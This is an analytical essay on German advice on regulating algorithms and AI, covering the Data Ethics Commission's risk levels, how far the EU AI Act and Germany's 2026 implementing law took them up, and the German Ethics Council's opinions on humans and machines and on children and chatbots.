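The commission wanted to put this scheme into a new EU Regulation on Algorithmic Systems. The regulation would be horizontal, meaning its basic rules would apply in every sector. These rules would cover which systems are allowed, how developers must design them, what operators must disclose, what rights affected people have and who supervises compliance. EU and national laws would then adapt the rules to each sector.

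The GDPR was not enough for this purpose, because algorithmic systems can harm people without processing personal data, as when a faulty program causes a factory robot to injure a worker. The commission acknowledged that lawmakers would have to work out where the new regulation ended and the GDPR began. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Wendehorst saw many of the German ideas in it, but also very important differences.

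Supervision would remain mainly with the authorities that already know each sector, so a financial regulator, for example, could check credit scores. The commission recommended a national centre of competence for algorithmic systems to support these authorities with technical and regulatory expertise. It also saw a role for consumer associations and competitors, which could go to court without waiting for an authority to act or for a victim to authorise them.

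In its proposals on liability, the commission compared autonomous systems with human assistants. It argued that a bank using a system to check its customers' creditworthiness should be liable to them at least as much as if an employee had done the checking. The commission rejected proposals to make highly autonomous systems legal persons, liable for the damage they cause. It considered the idea ethically indefensible if it assumes that humans and machines are equivalent, and useless if it just creates a new type of company.

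### Bitkom's objections

Industry associations objected on the day the opinion came out. The internet industry association eco (2019) described the proposals as a brake on digitalisation, and Bitkom (2019) warned of a mania for regulation. In a more mixed 46-page response the following April, Bitkom welcomed the commission's rejection of data ownership and agreed that ethically indefensible uses of data call for action, but thought the commission treated algorithms as dangerous in themselves.

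The commission chose a drinks machine as an example of a system that needs no special rules. Bitkom still objected that nobody will come to trust digital technology if even a drinks machine has potential for harm. It had a better point when it asked whether everything more dangerous than a drinks machine would need regulation. The pricing example suggests that the threshold for regulation is quite low, although Wendehorst later said that most algorithmic systems need none.

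The association also complained that the commission seemed to ignore how likely harm is. This is a misreading, because likelihood is one of the two components of criticality. The mistake is understandable, since the commission explained this a few pages before its recommendations on the five levels, which mention only the potential for harm.

Other objections are harder to answer. Bitkom wanted a definition of algorithmic systems and could not see how anyone would tell "significant" harm at Level 3 from "serious" harm at Level 4, or who would decide. The commission replied that lawmakers should develop the criteria. That was reasonable for an advisory body with a one-year deadline, but it left the most difficult part of the scheme unfinished, and a company could not have used the five levels as they stood to determine whether it needed a licence.

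Bitkom also wanted each sector to assess its own risks, because the same algorithm can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The commission had partly anticipated this by assessing systems together with their surroundings and planning sector-specific laws and supervisors beneath the general regulation. Bitkom and the commission still disagreed about whether a general regulation was necessary. Bitkom saw too little evidence of harm from non-personal data and feared that the new rules would duplicate or contradict the GDPR.

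In its most substantial objection, Bitkom argued that assessors should ask what would happen without the algorithm, because people make mistakes and discriminate too. The commission's criteria for severity and likelihood do not include this question. In the benefits office, caseworkers who choose files on instinct might wrongly suspect even more people than the algorithm's 990. An assessor who looks only at the software could therefore block an improvement. But the comparison is not enough on its own, since claimants also need to know why they are under suspicion and how to challenge it.

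Bitkom proposed three categories of its own. The law would expressly allow clearly harmless uses and ban clearly critical ones, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban. Any other use would be legal if the company took sufficient technical and organisational precautions, and would be treated like a harmless one if the company followed a code of conduct for its sector. Both schemes are based on risk, but they treat doubtful cases differently. A company with a Level 3 system might have to wait for a licence under the commission's scheme, whereas under Bitkom's it could start as soon as its precautions were in place.

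## How much of the Data Ethics Commission's proposal is in the EU AI Act

When the Data Ethics Commission presented its opinion, it addressed its main proposal on algorithms to the EU. Less than four months later, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, which set out ideas for legislation. The draft AI Act followed in April 2021 and the final Act in June 2024. The European Commission mentioned the German proposal at the White Paper and draft stages, but not as a model.

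### The White Paper of 2020

The White Paper summarizes the German commission's five levels in one sentence, alongside the prototype of a Danish data ethics seal and a voluntary certification system in Malta. It uses all three to illustrate "a real risk of fragmentation in the internal market" if the EU did nothing.

The German proposal is an odd example of fragmentation, because the Data Ethics Commission had itself asked for an EU regulation. The European Commission probably used it as an example for a legal reason. The EU may harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market only if differences between them obstruct trade or are likely to. The European Commission therefore needed evidence that member states were about to adopt different rules, and a detailed German scheme was useful evidence whatever it contained.

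The White Paper's scheme had two risk levels, compared with the Data Ethics Commission's five. The Dublin think tank IIEA explained in *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* that an application counted as high-risk only if it belonged to a listed sector, such as healthcare or transport, and its use was also likely to create significant risks. All other applications might get voluntary standards. The IIEA thought this lacked nuance because it would leave many risks without new rules and could overregulate other applications.

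### From two levels to four

The German government, which had appointed the Data Ethics Commission, defended only part of its advice when responding to the White Paper later in 2020. According to *Evaluierung* (2021), a review by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), the government asked for a somewhat more finely graded system and supported the European Commission's plans for documentation and record-keeping. But it was as cautious as the European Commission about binding transparency duties towards consumers, and it did not push for published risk assessments.

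Wendehorst, the German commission's co-spokesperson, also submitted a *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper* to the European Commission with the public lawyer Jens-Peter Schneider. It was one of more than 1,200 contributions.

The draft Act of April 2021 had the four levels that the final Act kept, with voluntary codes of conduct for the lowest. It also dropped the White Paper's test by sector. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the draft, explains that broad sectors are not much help because, for example, document-management software is low-risk even in the justice system.

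The impact assessment names the German commission again, in almost the same sentence as the White Paper, and cites its opinion in a footnote. As in the White Paper, the German proposal is the first item in a list of measures that member states were supposedly considering while they waited for European rules.

The draft's criteria for high-risk uses were quite close to those the Data Ethics Commission had used for criticality. Officials applied ten, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether people can avoid the system and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. But the European Commission used them to write a list, and decided against letting companies apply general criteria to their own systems because this would be costly and leave companies unsure whether the law covered them. Article 7 of the final Act keeps such criteria for future changes to the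 list. It also adds the benefits of a system, which partly addresses Bitkom's complaint that the German scheme considered only the harm.

### Other possible sources of the risk levels

By 2020 many people were proposing to regulate AI according to risk. *Risikoregulierung der KI* (Orwat, Folberth et al., 2020) lists the Data Ethics Commission among the proponents, alongside the Council of Europe and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The expert group recommended distinguishing classes of risk in June 2019, four months before the Data Ethics Commission's opinion came out, and had also urged the EU to ban the mass scoring of individuals. Canada issued a directive in 2019 that sorts the government's automated decision systems into four levels of impact.

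European product safety law is another source, and it probably shaped more of the Act's procedures than any ethics body did. In more than 20 product sectors, manufacturers must show that a product meets basic requirements before they sell it, and for some products an outside body must check this. The European Commission modelled the AI Act on this system. AI used as a safety component of a product counts as high-risk if the product already needs an outside check.

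Other EU institutions also asked for rules based on risk. The member states did so in the Council in June 2020, and the European Parliament adopted its own list of high-risk uses that October. The European Commission wrote that its list largely overlapped with Parliament's.

The strongest argument for German influence is that the German government wanted more risk levels than the 2020 White Paper had, and the 2021 draft then had more. Wendehorst also pointed out that the European Commission illustrated its levels with a similar pyramid in similar colours. But scholars of regulation have drawn pyramids since the early 1990s, and the Act has none of the features that would be hard to explain without the German opinion, namely the five levels, the term "criticality" and the live interface for supervisors. The opinion probably strengthened the case for an idea that already had wide support, but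 the evidence doesn't show that the Act would have looked different without it.

Orwat and colleagues also noticed that the German opinion discusses in some detail how algorithms can threaten human dignity, but does not turn this into criteria for assessing risk or connect it to the five levels. A lawmaker could therefore adopt the levels without the argument about dignity.

### Recommendations and articles compared

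The verdicts in this table concern uptake, not who inspired the provision.

| Subject | Data Ethics Commission (2019) | AI Act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All algorithmic systems | Art. 3(1): systems that infer how to generate their outputs | Partly adopted |
| Number of levels | Five | Arts. 5, 6 and 50: bans, high-risk rules, transparency duties; no rules for the rest | Partly adopted |
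| Banned uses | Full or partial ban on untenable systems | Art. 5: nine bans | Adopted |
| Prior approval | Licensing or other checks from Level 3 | Art. 43: usually the provider's own check | Partly adopted |
| Live interface | Possible from Level 4 | No provision | Dropped |
| Labelling of machines | Whenever people could mistake them for humans | Art. 50(1): unless it is obvious | Adopted |
| Individual explanations | In certain areas | Art. 86: for most listed high-risk uses | Adopted |
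| Published risk assessments | From Level 2 | Arts. 27 and 49: some users of high-risk systems, and only a summary is public | Partly adopted |
| Logging | For sensitive applications | Arts. 12, 19 and 26(6): high-risk systems | Adopted |
| Supervision | Sector authorities with a national centre to support them | Arts. 70 and 74: national authorities, including existing regulators | Adopted, except for the centre |

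The Act's scope moved away from the Data Ethics Commission's proposal during the negotiations. The 2021 draft covered rule-based software as well as machine learning, and Wendehorst described its definition of AI as extremely broad and flexible. Under the final definition, a system counts as AI only if it infers how to generate its outputs. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which the Data Ethics Commission had deliberately included.

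The benefits office's fraud software is high-risk under the Act if it was trained on old files and the office uses it to decide who keeps their benefits. Because the software profiles people, this is true whether a caseworker phones the claimant first or payments stop automatically. The German scheme could have put the first version at Level 2 and the second at Level 4. If an official wrote the scoring rules by hand, the Act probably does not apply, even if the same claimants lose their benefits.

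The biggest practical difference is in the checks before use. Under the Act, no authority has to approve software for hiring or credit scoring before companies use it. The company selling it assesses its own compliance, registers the system in an EU database and can then start selling. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for products that already needed it and for some biometric systems. The European Commission defended this approach in its impact assessment, arguing that the industry was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. In its consultation, 28% of respondents had supported outside assessment of high-risk systems and 21% had preferred self-assessment. The Act does not contradict the Data Ethics Commission on this point, because the Data Ethics Commission had not insisted on licensing.

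The right to an explanation was not in the 2021 draft. The European Parliament pushed for it, and Article 86 lets people ask for the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and the AI system's role in it. Parliament also revived the idea of a broader impact assessment, which the European Commission had rejected because companies must already assess risks to personal data. Article 27 requires one from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Public bodies must put a summary in the EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing. A bank sends its results to the supervisory authority and does not have to publish them, whereas the German commission wanted the public to see error rates.

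The Act partly adopts one of two German proposals on enforcement and leaves out the other. In 2021 Wendehorst criticised the lack of private enforcement, and the final Act partly addressed this by allowing consumer associations to bring collective actions (Article 110). But it does not make operators liable for their systems as they are for their employees. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would mainly have made it easier for victims to prove fault. It abandoned the proposal in 2025.

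### The banned uses

The Data Ethics Commission said little about which systems belong at Level 5. vzbv gives certain autonomous weapons as an example, and these are outside the AI Act altogether because it does not apply to purely military systems. Article 5 bans the following:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm
- harmful exploitation of a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation
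- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to disadvantages in an unrelated area of life
- predictions that a person will commit a crime, if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits
- indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons
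- use of biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing person
- since 2 December 2026, generation of child sexual abuse material, or of sexual images of real people without their consent

Only four of these were in the 2021 draft: manipulation, exploitation, social scoring and live identification by the police. Wendehorst raised several objections to them, some of which were resolved in the final text. She asked why the first two bans covered only physical or psychological harm, when manipulation can also cost people money, and the Act now refers to significant harm in general. She also doubted that the ban on social scoring should apply only to public authorities, and it now applies to companies too. She wanted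 protection for very individual weaknesses as well as those of certain groups, but lawmakers added only people's social or economic situation. The biometric ban still covers only live identification by the police, and she had questioned both limits.

The manipulation ban is the closest match to the German opinion, which held that deceiving and manipulating people can violate their dignity, but the Act bans much less than that. A shopping website that uses AI to nudge customers into buying slightly more than they intended is probably legal, because the harm is not significant. The German opinion also rejected the total monitoring of a person, which no ban in the Act covers as such. The ban on social scoring depends on how someone treats people because of their scores, not on how much data was collected to produce them.

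### The consumer federation's evaluations

The federation vzbv checked several times whether lawmakers were following the commission's advice. It had a seat on the commission, so it was assessing recommendations it had helped write. For its *Evaluierung* (April 2020), vzbv chose ten of the 75 recommendations and rated each on a five-point scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". None got more than three points.

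Two recommendations were "partly" implemented: data portability, which lets people take their data to another provider, and the logging of sensitive systems. Five were "hardly" implemented: stricter rules on profiling, protection of anonymised data, rules for data trustees, the graded risk levels and the labelling of machines. The remaining three were "not" implemented: individual explanations, published risk assessments and the national centre of competence.

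In October 2021, with the draft Act available, vzbv again concluded that the plans in Brussels and Berlin fell well short of the recommendations it had examined. It welcomed the new requirements for training data and did not criticise the labelling rules. But it considered the risk levels unbalanced and full of gaps, especially where AI can cause financial harm, citing software that insurers use as a lie detector. vzbv suspected that both governments were under strong pressure from business, but gave no evidence.

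That assessment is now out of date in several places. The final Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, which probably covers an insurer's lie detector if it analyses voices or faces. It also lists pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance. All three recommendations that vzbv rated as "not implemented" in 2020 have since become law at least in part.

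Other laws took up some of the recommendations on data. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 requires data intermediaries to be neutral, as the Data Ethics Commission had wanted. It also prohibits people who reuse certain protected public-sector data from re-identifying individuals, a far narrower rule than the general criminal ban the commission proposed. The portability rules in the Digital Markets Act of 2022 apply only to the largest platforms, a limit that the German consumer federation vzbv had already criticised. But the Data Act of 2023 gives users of connected devices a right to the data those devices produce.

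On profiling, judges did more than lawmakers. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if lenders rely heavily on the score. The ruling is close to the Data Ethics Commission's argument about algorithm-driven decisions, in which a person formally decides but mostly follows the algorithm's output.

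The 2026 delay of the high-risk rules also postponed the duties on logging and impact assessments to December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it will probably have little effect before then. Of the recommendations that vzbv tracked in the AI Act, chatbot labelling is the main one that companies already have to follow.

### Germany's implementing law

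Under the AI Act, each member state chooses its own supervisory authorities. Germany should have named them by August 2025 but took almost a year longer. Its law is dated 22 July 2026 and appeared six days later in the Bundesgesetzblatt as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

The central authority is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Regulators that already supervise a sector keep their role, so the financial regulator BaFin is responsible for AI in finance. According to the summary of the government's draft in KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), 16 state authorities remain in charge in areas such as education and social services. The draft also treated tests of AI systems under real conditions as approved if the authority did not answer within 30 days,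 which is much less strict than the licensing that the Data Ethics Commission had considered.

The law also creates a coordination and competence centre within the Federal Network Agency, and this centre does resemble the commission's proposal. Lawmakers in the Bundestag amended the bill to strengthen the centre's coordinating role. The centre is to offer other authorities training, general information and recommendations on how to test systems. Lawmakers also set up a committee on AI for the federal government and the states. In the bill it sent to the Bundestag, the government estimated that all the agency's new tasks would cost about 6.2 million euros a year.

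In 2020, Bitkom doubted that a general regulation was necessary. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), it called the law good news for companies because they now know which authority is responsible for what. The internet industry association eco (2026) also welcomed the agency's central role but complained that the centre cannot issue instructions to other authorities. With 16 states involved, companies might well get different answers to the same question. But the Data Ethics Commission had not asked for such a power, since it intended its centre only to support the existing authorities.

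The new centre differs from the commission's proposal in two ways. It deals with the AI Act, so it has no clear responsibility for the simpler algorithms that the commission also wanted supervised. It also belongs to an agency that supervises companies itself, which could make its advice more practical but less independent. The law that the Bundestag passed requires the government to evaluate how well the authorities work with the centre, and to take the views of consumer organisations into account.

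In October 2021, vzbv still knew of no government plan for a centre of competence. It hoped Germany would instead equip its future market surveillance authority to do the same job, which is roughly what happened. Klaus Müller, who had represented vzbv on the Data Ethics Commission, still headed the federation then and became president of the Federal Network Agency in March 2022. This is a closer personal link than any between the commission and the AI Act itself, although the government and parliament decided which agency to use and how to design the centre.

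## The German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion on humans and machines

In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, asked the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), a standing body, for a multidisciplinary opinion on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. This request was much more open than the questions the government had written for the Data Ethics Commission, which had a year to answer them. The council heard experts in public on 25 February 2021 and published the edited transcript as *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021). It published its opinion on 20 March 2023, almost two and a half years after the request and four months after ChatGPT came out.

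When the opinion appeared, the draft AI Act was almost two years old. The council chose to concentrate on what happens to people when they hand over tasks that only humans used to perform, rather than on the law. None of its 24 members attached a dissent, though they disagreed on a few points in the text.

### From reason to responsibility

In *Humans and Machines* (2023), the German Ethics Council concluded that software neither acts nor bears responsibility. The argument in the English summary starts from the concept of reason.

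In the council's view, reason requires intelligence but goes beyond it. People use theoretical reason to find out what is true, and practical reason to act responsibly over a long period and so lead a fulfilling life. Practical reason requires eight abilities, including understanding moral terms, empathizing, weighing conflicting values and controlling one's impulses. The council accepted that AI systems may overlap with some of these abilities. But it thought the abilities depend on each other and on a body, and that people exercise them as members of a society and a culture. It therefore attributed neither kind of reason to the software it examined.

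The council defines action as purposive, intentional and controlled behaviour. Someone who sneezes and wakes a baby has not acted in this sense. A program that refuses a loan may change the applicant's life, but it has not acted either, because it has no purposes of its own.

The council then tied responsibility to the capacity to act. It analysed responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, to whom, before which authority, for what, and under which norm. In the loan example, a bank manager might be responsible to the applicant, before a court, for the refusal, under anti-discrimination law. The program cannot take the manager's place, so responsibility stays with the people behind the system, in their different roles and sometimes as part of an institution. The council admitted that it is often hard to say how much responsibility each person bears.

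The council reasoned that if machines could act intentionally, they could also bear responsibility, and people would have to treat them as persons. Almost all of its argument therefore depends on the claim that machines have no intentions.

One sentence in the English summary seems to contradict that claim, but it is a mistranslation. In a passage on bias, it says that complex systems "could harbour an explicit intention to discriminate". The German original, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), says that intentions to discriminate could be hidden ("versteckt") in complex systems. Those intentions belong to people. An employer might, for example, commission a hiring program that screens out older applicants by their year of graduation, and then blame the result on the data. The German sentence fits the council's argument, and the English one is not evidence that the council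 believed in malicious software.

### Narrow, broad and strong AI

The council distinguished three forms of AI:

- Narrow AI simulates human abilities in one domain to carry out specific tasks. A program that looks for tumours in X-ray images is an example.
- Broad AI can do this across many domains, like a chatbot that translates letters, writes code and explains tax forms.
- Strong AI would go beyond even a perfect simulation of human thought. It would have mental states, insight and emotions.

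Narrow and broad AI differ in degree, whereas strong AI would differ from both in kind. Performance alone can therefore never show that a system is strong AI, and a model that outperformed people at every task might still count as broad.

The council presented the opinion to the press with more certainty than it had put in writing. Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon (2023) spoke for it in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*. Alena Buyx, then the chair, asked whether machine intelligence could ever equal human intelligence and whether even future machines could act with full intention, and said the short answer was no. In the written summary, the council is less consistent. It finds that existing systems lack understanding, calls it questionable whether complex machines could ever have human reason, and at one point declares that nobody can simulate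 thinking as such. The first of these claims would have been enough for advice to a parliament in 2023.

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and one of the vice-chairs, described the opinion as opposing two mistakes: seeing humans as highly developed machines and seeing AI as a kind of human. For this reason, the German text usually spells "Künstliche Intelligenz" with a capital K, as a proper name. The council regarded "intelligence" in this term as a metaphor.

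### The functionalist objection

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Fear, for example, is the state that danger typically causes and that typically makes a creature flee. If only the role matters, the same state could occur in a brain or a computer, which philosophers call multiple realisability. An intention might then be a state that steers behaviour towards a goal, adjusts to obstacles and ends when the system reaches the goal. A sufficiently complex program could have such a state without a body.

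The council objected to functionalism by appealing to phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Someone who knows everything about the causes and effects of pain may still not know what pain feels like, so a description of functions seems to leave something out. This is a serious problem for functionalism, but it is less clear that it helps the council's argument about responsibility. That argument depends on intention, and a person can intend to catch a train without feeling anything in particular. The council also noted that phenomenal consciousness limits what anyone can know about another being's experience. It is therefore hard to prove either that a machine feels something or that it feels nothing.

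The German Ethics Council's other answer was the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room and answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. To people outside, the answers look like those of a native speaker, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following formal rules is not enough for understanding. The Council added that the knowledge of Chinese belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

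This addition suits a phrase book much better than it suits machine learning. The council itself explained that systems develop strategies in training that even specialists with full access to the code cannot entirely follow. It also mentioned MuZero, which beats people at Go. MuZero's developers could not have written down its strategy, because they don't play nearly as well. Similarly, engineers can train a Chinese translation model without knowing any Chinese.

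In a well-known response to Searle, functionalists argue that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, instructions and notes understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the instructions, leave the room and still understand no Chinese. Philosophers have debated this ever since.

The council's most distinctive argument is that people acquire reason through the body, by perceiving, moving and living with others, and that this limits how far anyone can formalise or simulate it. But even if the council is right about how humans come to reason, there could be other routes. A robot with sensors and years of experience among people would have at least part of what the council found missing. The council would presumably answer that such a robot only simulates taking part in human life, which again raises the question of whether a good enough simulation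 could be the real thing.

Some philosophers require less of an agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that a system can be a moral agent without a mind if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state by itself and adapts. A program that refuses loans might well act under this definition. But they did not consider such systems responsible in the way people are, so they would largely agree with the council about blame, though not about whether machines can act.

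Companies are a harder case because the law makes them pay damages even though they have no bodies or feelings. The council's approach can account for this, since the council accepted that several people can act collectively, and a company, unlike software, has members who plan together and can act on its behalf.

Much of the council's practical advice would hold even if functionalists were right that a program can have intentions. Such a program still could not pay compensation or resign, and a company that could blame it would have less reason to be careful. The Data Ethics Commission had rejected legal personhood for machines four years earlier without relying on a theory of embodied reason. The philosophy matters more for the council's claim that a machine can never be a "personal counterpart" to a patient or a pupil, however convincingly it simulates empathy.

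### Whether a machine expands or diminishes authorship

In its press release, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023) said that the key question in any ethical assessment of AI is how it affects human authorship, meaning people's capacity to originate their actions and answer for them. The council said that delegating a task to a machine should expand people's authorship and options for action, not diminish them.

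To apply the test, an assessor has to establish how much of a task the machine takes over, who uses it, who else it affects, and how each person's options change over time. A navigation app, for example, expands drivers' options by letting them find their way in cities they have never visited. After some years, however, they may be unable to get home without it, and people on a once quiet street may have to live with the traffic it sends past their homes.

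The Data Ethics Commission had begun with human dignity, and a violation of dignity calls for a ban. The council's test instead concerns authorship, which comes in degrees, and the same system can increase it for one person and reduce it for another. This makes the test more useful for ordinary decisions about software, most of which do not violate anybody's dignity, but also less decisive, because the council gave no method for comparing gains with losses. In one recommendation it demanded that more options for some must not leave others worse off, especially the disadvantaged, which would rule out the navigation app. In its closing remarks it asked only that people take such effects into consideration.

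### Medicine, schools and public communication

The council applied the test in four fields that differ in how far AI has spread and how much human work it replaces. In all four, some people have much more power than others.

| Field | Delegation the council saw as useful | Where it objected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Finding tumours earlier; searching research data | Replacing doctors completely |
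| Schools | Tutoring on defined topics; removing language and physical barriers | Replacing teachers completely; monitoring emotions with current technology |
| Public communication | Sorting and filtering more posts than people could handle | Leaving the rules of debate to a few companies |
| Public administration | Giving officials data to check their intuitions | Accepting recommendations without examination |

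The council supported AI in medicine more strongly than its philosophy might suggest. It held that if careful studies show an application is superior to conventional treatment, all the relevant patients must have access to it. It also held that doctors must not lose skills through lack of practice and that patients must not be made to feel like objects. It wanted patients to receive more explanation and support as machines take over more tasks.

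Psychotherapy is the field where machines have come closest to replacing professionals. Apps reach people who would otherwise start therapy too late or never, but the council worried about poor quality control, privacy and emotional attachment to the app. It held that even severe staff shortages cannot justify replacing doctors completely. But for someone with no prospect of seeing a therapist this year, the alternative to the app may be no treatment. Bitkom had similarly complained that the Data Ethics Commission judged machines without asking what would happen in their absence. The council's best answer is that governments would stop training therapists if they could hand out apps instead, but the opinion's summary offers no evidence for this political claim.

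The council based its advice on schools on the idea that education means learning to judge and decide for oneself. It accepted programs that teach vocabulary or arithmetic, as long as they do not damage the relationship between teacher and pupil. Software that films a class to measure attention and emotion was more controversial. All the members doubted that current technology justifies its use. Some could imagine accepting it later if it were shown to improve learning without an unacceptable loss of privacy or autonomy, while others wanted schools to ban attention monitoring altogether.

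Algorithms that select social media posts save people time but also replace their own judgement of what is relevant. Human moderators often have only seconds to judge a post, and many have to watch footage of executions and child abuse. Moderation software can spare them some of this, but it often misses the cultural context and deletes legal posts. The council wanted platforms to offer their content without personalisation and to let users choose to see views opposed to their own. It also suggested considering a public European platform, perhaps under a foundation independent of the state. Some members wanted to extend broadcasting rules on diversity and objectivity to news on social media.

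### Public administration and the Austrian job-prospects system

People usually cannot choose another benefits office the way they can change their doctor or leave a social network, so the council expected more from the state. It also saw a basic limit to automation in German law, where people have unconditional rights to protection and weighing consequences alone therefore never determines what is lawful. The judgment on hijacked aircraft belongs to the same tradition.

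The opinion's main example of what can go wrong was Austria's AMAS, a system that estimates an unemployed person's chances of finding work. The Austrian employment service planned to sort people into three groups by these chances and concentrate its expensive support on the middle group, where it expected the most benefit for the money. The country's data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, and years of litigation followed.

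The German Ethics Council took up the criticism that AMAS put the goals of a restrictive fiscal policy above individual need. This objection would apply even if every forecast were accurate. If the system correctly predicts that a 55-year-old bookkeeper has a poor chance of finding a job, someone must still decide whether to offer less help, because the money will achieve little, or more, because the need is greater. That decision is political, which is easy to overlook once it has been written into a program as a threshold.

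The council also thought that the conversation between official and claimant is part of the help. Claimants who work out their needs with an official may regain a sense that they can influence their own lives. If a program determines those needs for them, even generous payments may have little lasting effect. The idea of authorship adds to the usual concerns about accuracy and discrimination, because a program could be accurate and fair and still leave people feeling powerless.

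Judith Simon, a philosopher who had also sat on the Data Ethics Commission, gave a more extreme example at the press conference. If software gives a person a 99% chance of committing a crime, nobody can know whether this person is the one in a hundred who won't. A probation officer who relies on experience also makes mistakes, probably more of them. The example is therefore a better argument against punishing or restricting people because of a forecast than against using software to make one.

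### Automation bias and the duty to give reasons

The council worried that automation bias could let a program introduced to support officials end up, in effect, making their decisions, without anyone intending it. As officials find that the program is usually right, they check its output less. The Data Ethics Commission had described the result as an algorithm-driven decision, and the council was more interested in how authorities gradually come to make decisions this way.

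As a remedy, the council asked authorities to make it difficult for officials to accept the software's recommendations without examining them. It proposed examining a reversal of the duty to give reasons, so that officials would have to justify following the software rather than departing from it. In the German text, the council is equally cautious and only asks whether this could be a suitable precaution.

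Requiring officials to justify agreeing with software, instead of departing from it, would remove an incentive to defer to it but could create a much stronger incentive to reject its recommendations. For example, an official might handle 40 files a day, disagree with the software about four of them and need ten minutes to write each justification. If only disagreement requires a justification, an official who judges each file honestly spends 40 minutes a day writing them, and could avoid this by agreeing with every recommendation. If only agreement requires one, the official has to justify 36 decisions, which takes six hours, and could avoid this by rejecting every recommendation, including the good ones. Requiring reasons in all 40 cases would remove both incentives but take 400 minutes, which is most of a working day.

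Officials under this pressure would probably paste in a standard sentence. The reversal might work better for a few serious decisions, such as taking a child into care, where an official needs to think about each case anyway. This would fit another of the council's recommendations, that individual consideration becomes more important the more a decision affects someone's legal position.

The council generally demands that a person with the power to decide stand at the end of any technical process, and that this person be both able and obliged to take responsibility. To be able to, the person needs time, training and access to the basis of the decision. The obligation means that the person cannot blame the computer. An official with too many files can be obliged to take responsibility without having the time needed to do so.

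The council did not make clear whether a person with decision-making authority must decide every case. German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, within limits, and tax offices use them for routine assessments. In the German version of the recommendation, people with this authority must remain visible ("sichtbar bleiben") at the end of the process. A tax office could satisfy this by naming an official who answers for the assessments and can correct them. But in the same recommendation, the council wanted AI to support decisions, not replace them, which would rule out automated assessments. The council did not say which requirement should take priority for a tax bill that nobody disputes.

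The council said that police programs that forecast crimes can protect victims, but warned that they can also entrench a view of people as data points and draw attention away from the social causes of crime. It wanted a broad public debate about this, and noted that a state under the rule of law cannot prevent every offence.

### Matches with European law

The opinion contains 49 recommendations, 39 for the four fields and ten that apply to all of them. Outside the chapter on public communication, few specify a law that needs changing, so their uptake is harder to trace than that of the Data Ethics Commission's proposals. Where European law matches the council's views, the dates mostly suggest that the provisions came from other sources.

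The AI Act's article on human oversight names automation bias, but the European Commission had included this in the draft of April 2021. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, already required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The council thought that law's transparency rules did not go far enough.

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in schools and universities is a better candidate for a provision the opinion influenced. The ban was not in the 2021 draft, and the European Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023, three months after the opinion. But the EU's data protection authorities had called for a ban on most emotion recognition two years earlier, and the Ethics Council itself was divided on the issue. The timing makes some influence possible, but there is little reason to suspect it.

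The council's most unusual proposal was a reversed duty to give reasons, under which people would have to explain why they followed a system's output. Finding this duty in a statute would be the best evidence of the council's influence, but the AI Act does not include it. The Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard its output.

### Children and chatbots

In June 2024 the council held a public event on AI and the formation of opinion, which Simon moderated, according to the programme (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024). A newly composed council started work that November under the criminal lawyer Helmut Frister. In October 2025 Julia Klöckner, the President of the Bundestag, asked it to consider the effects of social media on young people.

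The council replied on 11 June 2026 with *Schutz, Teilhabe und Befähigung von Kindern und Jugendlichen in der digitalen Welt* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2026), an ad hoc opinion, which is a shorter and faster format. The council reported that 21.5% of Germans aged 10 to 17 used social media in a risky way in autumn 2025, and another 6.6% in a pathological way. Australia had banned social media accounts for under-16s in December 2025. In Germany, the SPD and CDU, both governing parties, had called for a minimum age of 14, and the Greens later did the same.

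The council advised against a new statutory minimum age for social media. This time it judged by the welfare of the child, which includes being protected, taking part in society and learning to use media responsibly. In *No blanket social media ban for children and teenagers* (2026), the council warned that a ban might drive children to chatbots, which the law regulates even less. Frister and Simon (2026), in *Statements anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Ad-hoc-Stellungnahme*, added that chatbots are becoming the first place children take their questions and needs, and can make them emotionally dependent. Simon compared a general ban to mowing a vegetable bed to get rid of the dandelions.

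The warning about chatbots is a good argument against a ban that covers only social media, but not against a wider one. The European Parliament had already supported age limits for chatbots and video platforms too in November 2025. To oppose a wider ban, the council has to rely on what children would lose and on the burden on adults, who would also have to prove their age.

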